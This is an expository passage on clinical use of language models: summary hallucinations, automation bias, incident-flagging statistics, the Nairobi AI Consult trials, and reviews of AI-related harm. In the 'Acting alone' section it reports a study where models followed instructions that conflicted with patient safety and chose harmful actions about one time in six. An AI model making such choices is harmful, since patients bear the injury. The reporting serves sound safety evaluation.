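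Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases. Model drafts that the physicians edited were more complete than notes they wrote themselves (4.23 versus 4.03 out of 5) but less complete than the unedited drafts (4.34). Physicians in the NOHARM study likewise left out appropriate actions that their AI assistant had suggested.

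Checking everything is a lot of work in a busy hospital. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a tool that summarises patient records in a seven-hospital system. Researchers ran an automated detector on 671 summaries, and it flagged 11.79% of their 40,452 statements as hallucinated. On average, each summary had about 60 statements, and about seven were flagged. Some of these flags are probably wrong, since the detector's labels differed from physicians' on 3% of statements in a small validation set.

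The tool also used only 5.8% of a patient's notes on average. A good summary may not need most of them, but a doctor who wanted to be sure that nothing important was missing would have to read the other 94%, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Missing details were also the main concern in a study of 384 discharges, described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), in which physicians used the model's text in 57% of their final notes.

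### What reviewers miss

Hospitals often rely on the doctor's signature as the safeguard. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

A trial in a children's emergency department shows how uneven checking can be. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes the results, which the researchers posted as a preprint in October 2026. They randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model drafts. Doctors caught most of the invented material but few of the abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly:

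| Error in the model's drafts | Number | Doctors corrected | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 61–93% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13–48% |

Doctors removed 24 of these 44 errors, or 55%. A doctor who has just examined the child will probably notice an invented finding, but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it can be a plausible phrase in the expected place. Nobody rated any error in the final records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 model-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 6%.

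Counting edits alone would not have shown a hospital what its doctors missed, because they changed 48 of the 58 drafts and so appeared to review them carefully. To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital has to compare both the unedited draft and the final document with the patient's record.

Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows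 that experience gives only partial protection, but its figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic because the AI product was simulated and was wrong unusually often.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested language models more directly. With a model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. This depended heavily on whether the advice came with a supporting citation:

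| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and accepted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Citations made physicians more willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. The clinical tools that did best on NOHARM search medical references before they answer. If these tools display those references, physicians may be especially unlikely to reject the few dangerous answers they give.

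People also defer more when advice is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A doctor can check a suggested dose in a minute. An investigator checking a claim about why the heparin overdose happened might have to open the drug drawer, read the pharmacy's stock records and interview the day nurse. Investigators may therefore trust a model's root cause analysis more than they should, though nobody has tested this.

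Even without automation bias, a second reader helps only if it fails on different cases, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues. Suppose a clinician misses 20% of problems and a model misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 2% of problems (0.20 × 0.10) will be missed by both. If the clinician misses every problem the model misses, that figure rises to 10%, and the clinician adds nothing to the model. A hospital could measure the actual overlap by having staff and the model assess the same cases separately. Exam results give some reason for concern. In the study by Desai and colleagues, most of Claude's wrong answers were also the most popular wrong answers among people.

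### Flagging cases for review

PSEBench tests the judgement a tool would need to flag reportable events, and the best models gave the right verdict about 95% of the time. A hospital can't tell from that figure alone how many of the tool's flags would be right, because this also depends on how rare reportable events are.

In a hypothetical hospital, staff file 1,000 incident reports, of which 20 describe reportable events. A tool flags 95% of the reportable events (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the other reports (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 of the 20 reportable events and misses one, but it also flags 98 of the other 980 reports. About one in six of the 117 flags is correct.

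If *p* is the share of reports that are reportable, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The same tool would look much better on a test with more reportable events. Of PSEBench's 146 clause cards for complete cases, 45 (31%) lead to "reportable". The second row of this table, in which every figure is hypothetical, uses that share. The other rows keep the original 20 events and change the tool's threshold:

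| Tool | Reportable events in 1,000 reports | Flags | Flags that are right | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 20 | 117 | 19 (16%) | 1 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | 308 | 362 | 293 (81%) | 15 |
| Stricter: sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | 20 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 4 |
| Looser: sensitivity 99%, specificity 70% | 20 | 314 | 20 (6%) | 0 |

A tool whose flags are right one time in six could still be useful, because reading 117 reports takes far less time than reading 1,000. The false alarms become a problem if staff get so used to them that they stop reading the flagged reports carefully. The stricter tool would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss four reportable events instead of one.

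The missed event is harder to find, since it is somewhere among 883 reports that nobody may read. If staff checked 100 of those at random, they would have only an 11% chance of finding it. To measure a tool's sensitivity, a hospital therefore needs staff to read every report for a while, whether or not the tool flags it. If the tool found 19 of 20 reportable events in that period, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from 76% to 99%, so the hospital would need several thousand reports for a good estimate. PSEBench can't replace this review, because its incidents are invented and its mix of cases is artificial.

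The worst latent conditions may also lie behind events that aren't reportable, and whether a model can pick out those reports remains untested.

### A safety net in Nairobi clinics

The best evidence on flagging in live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to flag possible errors during a visit. Penda's experience shows what happens when clinicians receive a model's warnings every day, but it doesn't test reasoning about incidents because the tool deals with the care of individual patients.

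In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. The advice was actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result. The model again expanded some abbreviations wrongly. For example, it read "FGC" ("fair general condition") as "female genital circumcision".

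Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice, so Penda redesigned the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the second version, which checks each stage of a visit in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician may open, and a red alert means the clinician must acknowledge it before the visit can continue.

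Much of the work went into deciding when to interrupt clinicians. Early alerts arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, when the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check, which could produce a cycle of pop-ups. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs but relaxed them for gaps in the patient's history, because clinicians would have had to change their note-taking too much to avoid them. Benchmarking the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems.

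Korom and colleagues then compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The effect grew after an induction period, once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they learned to avoid the errors.

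These results suggest that design and rollout matter, but Penda also kept adjusting the tool during the induction period, so we can't tell how much the encouragement contributed. The raters worked from clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found reductions of 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, which were larger than those the physicians found. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

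A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used the second version of the tool. The trial assigned 103 officers to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

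After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the raw difference because patients were unevenly spread. One large clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

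The tool did improve the clinicians' notes. Reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate in the group that used it. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, although the four cents exclude the cost of building and supporting the system. The expert panel found no serious adverse event related to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms, which matter a great deal in patient safety.

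The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. It judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of these unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow it fully, which is the opposite of automation bias. A hospital should therefore measure both how often staff accept bad advice and how often they ignore good advice.

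### Acting alone

Existing results give little support for letting a model act without someone reviewing its decisions before they take effect. On PSEBench, even Gemini 3.1 Pro asked no questions in 9% of the cases where a fact was missing. In the NHS study, the model's output was fully correct for fewer than half the patients, though it could not ask questions.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. It argues that the evidence of safety for triage without a clinician "does not yet exist". A missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary scan, so a safe system has to look for the dangerous diagnosis as well as the likely one. Often the patient hasn't mentioned the fact that would reveal the dangerous diagnosis.

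In a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public, three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers supplied the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem themselves. In a separate test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the patient's history to 20%. The share of cases in which a model recognised that it couldn't decide yet rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

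Studies of autonomous systems also tend to leave out difficult patients. One system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters, but only after the researchers excluded diagnoses below a confidence threshold. In the excluded encounters, the diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time. Such a threshold makes sense if a clinician sees the patients below it, but the system then acts alone only on the easier cases.

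Sivanathan and colleagues trace the problem to how models are trained, since neither predicting probable text nor pleasing users teaches a model that some errors are far more serious than others. This part of their argument is less convincing, because better training can evidently change the behaviour. The study with members of the public used older models such as GPT-4o, and on PSEBench the newest models asked for missing facts much more often than most of the others. Their point about the lack of evidence is harder to dispute, since only 19 of the 4,609 studies in a review they cite were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

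A model that acts alone must also refuse unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases in which an instruction conflicted with the patient's safety, and had them choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. Without a reminder, the models made a harmful choice 16.6% of the time. With a brief reminder to verify or escalate such requests, this fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

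The reminder reduced harmful choices by 39% and is only a few lines of text, so a hospital has little reason not to try it. But a reminder is a weak action on the action hierarchy, and the models still made a harmful choice about one time in ten. A model processes the reminder every time, unlike nurses, who stop noticing a sign on a drawer, but the model may still fail to act on it. In the heparin case, ordering software that rejected any dose above a fixed limit would block an order for 50,000 units regardless of the model's output.

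The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of these sets of ten, so a model that answers a case safely in a test may not do so in use. The cases were multiple choice, and 501 of them were variants of 50 templates. The researchers say their figures do not estimate the risk of deployed systems.

No test described so far has let a model close incident reports or change a hospital's procedures and then measured what happened to patients. Until one does, a hospital that gives a model this authority would be testing the effects on its own patients.

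### Investigating failures of AI tools

Hospitals will need a way to learn from the errors that get through. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, at which they review deaths and complications without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar review for harm and near misses that involve AI. Staff would detect an event, record the basic facts, preserve the evidence, review the case with people from several professions, and track corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline.

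The proposal separates what frontline staff can record from what an investigator has to recover later:

| Who records it | What the review needs |
|---|---|
| Frontline staff | The tool and who used it; the clinical situation; the prompt or other input; the output; what a safe output would have been; what staff did next; the actual or possible harm; how someone noticed |
| Investigator | The model version; the settings in which it ran; the audit logs; the source of the data; earlier similar events; controls at the hospital and the supplier |

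Hospitals have to save the model's input and output when it is used, because they may not be able to reproduce them later. When researchers regenerated summaries with the record tool that Yesil Science describes, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The supplier may also have updated the model before the review. Mui and colleagues recommend recording missing logs as a weakness for the hospital to correct.

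Reviewers then describe each event by its trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. Suppose, in a variation on the heparin case, that a model had drafted the handover note and had not mentioned the stronger vials:

| Part | Description |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The pharmacy announced the new stock by email, outside the patient's record |
| Mechanism | The model summarised only the patient's record, so the note contained no warning |
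| Clinical pathway | The night nurse relied on the note and gave ten times the dose |
| Corrective action | Remove the stronger vials from the drawer, display doses in units and add stock warnings to the handover template |

Blaming only the model or only the nurse would miss most of this. In the approach Mui and colleagues call "tool-in-loop attribution", reviewers trace where risk entered or spread, from the data the model received to what staff did with its output. This is systems-based patient safety reasoning that treats the model as part of the work system. The four labels don't indicate how strong a corrective action is, so a hospital should also grade its actions on the hierarchy.

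The proposal has had little testing. Two of its authors applied it to five illustrative cases, such as a repeat prescription for a drug that a patient should take weekly, not daily, and agreed on all 20 classifications. Since they had helped design the scheme, their agreement doesn't show that staff at another hospital would classify a messy real event the same way.

According to Mui and colleagues, the SAFER Guides, sponsored by the US federal office for health information technology, set minimum conditions for approved use of an AI tool. A hospital should evaluate the tool before deployment, document its policies, verify that clinicians are trained and keep monitoring the tool in use. Reviewers should treat not doing so as a failure in its own right.

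Guidance on human oversight is less specific. *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, which cites documents from the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that such guidance regularly calls for a human check but seldom specifies where in the work it belongs or how a hospital could find out whether it helps. In the children's emergency department, a doctor reviewed the drafts and most of the wrong abbreviations still got through, so a rule requiring only a human reviewer would not have prevented those errors. Some tools may also fall outside a regulator's remit. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, which left oversight of the trial to ethics committees, other authorities and an independent safety board.

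### The harms of haste and of delay

The case for waiting rests partly on the Nairobi trial. A carefully designed tool, used in clinics with regular audits and good digital records, improved the notes but showed no clear benefit to patients within two weeks. A less prepared hospital might get the tool's errors without better notes. A model can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients, and staff who rely on it for years may lose the skill to notice. No trial has tested models for incident analysis, so hospitals have no trial evidence that they improve even the written reports.

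But current care is also dangerous. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an estimate that diagnostic error permanently disables or kills 795,000 people in the United States each year. In the review of Penda's first tool, physicians found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' own initial notes and harmful advice in 7.8% of the model's responses. Notes and advice aren't directly comparable, but these figures make it hard to argue that care without the tool was the safe option. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

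Delay may matter most where there are few doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A clinical officer in Nairobi often has no senior colleague to consult, so without a model's advice they may get no second opinion. Large hospitals face a milder version of this problem, because incident reports arrive faster than analysts can read them closely.

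These figures show how much harm a tool could prevent if it works. The 22,000 visits are an estimate of errors avoided, and the later trial could not confirm that fewer errors meant fewer treatment failures. The argument against delaying deployment is therefore strongest for roles in which mistakes are easy to catch, and weakest for letting a tool act alone.

A hospital can also gather evidence without exposing patients to a model's mistakes. It could run a flagging tool on every new incident report for several months while staff make their decisions without seeing the output. For each reportable event that the tool or staff missed, the hospital could then find out why. If the tool regularly found events that staff had overlooked, the hospital would have a reason to start showing staff its output, and would already know roughly how many false alarms to expect.
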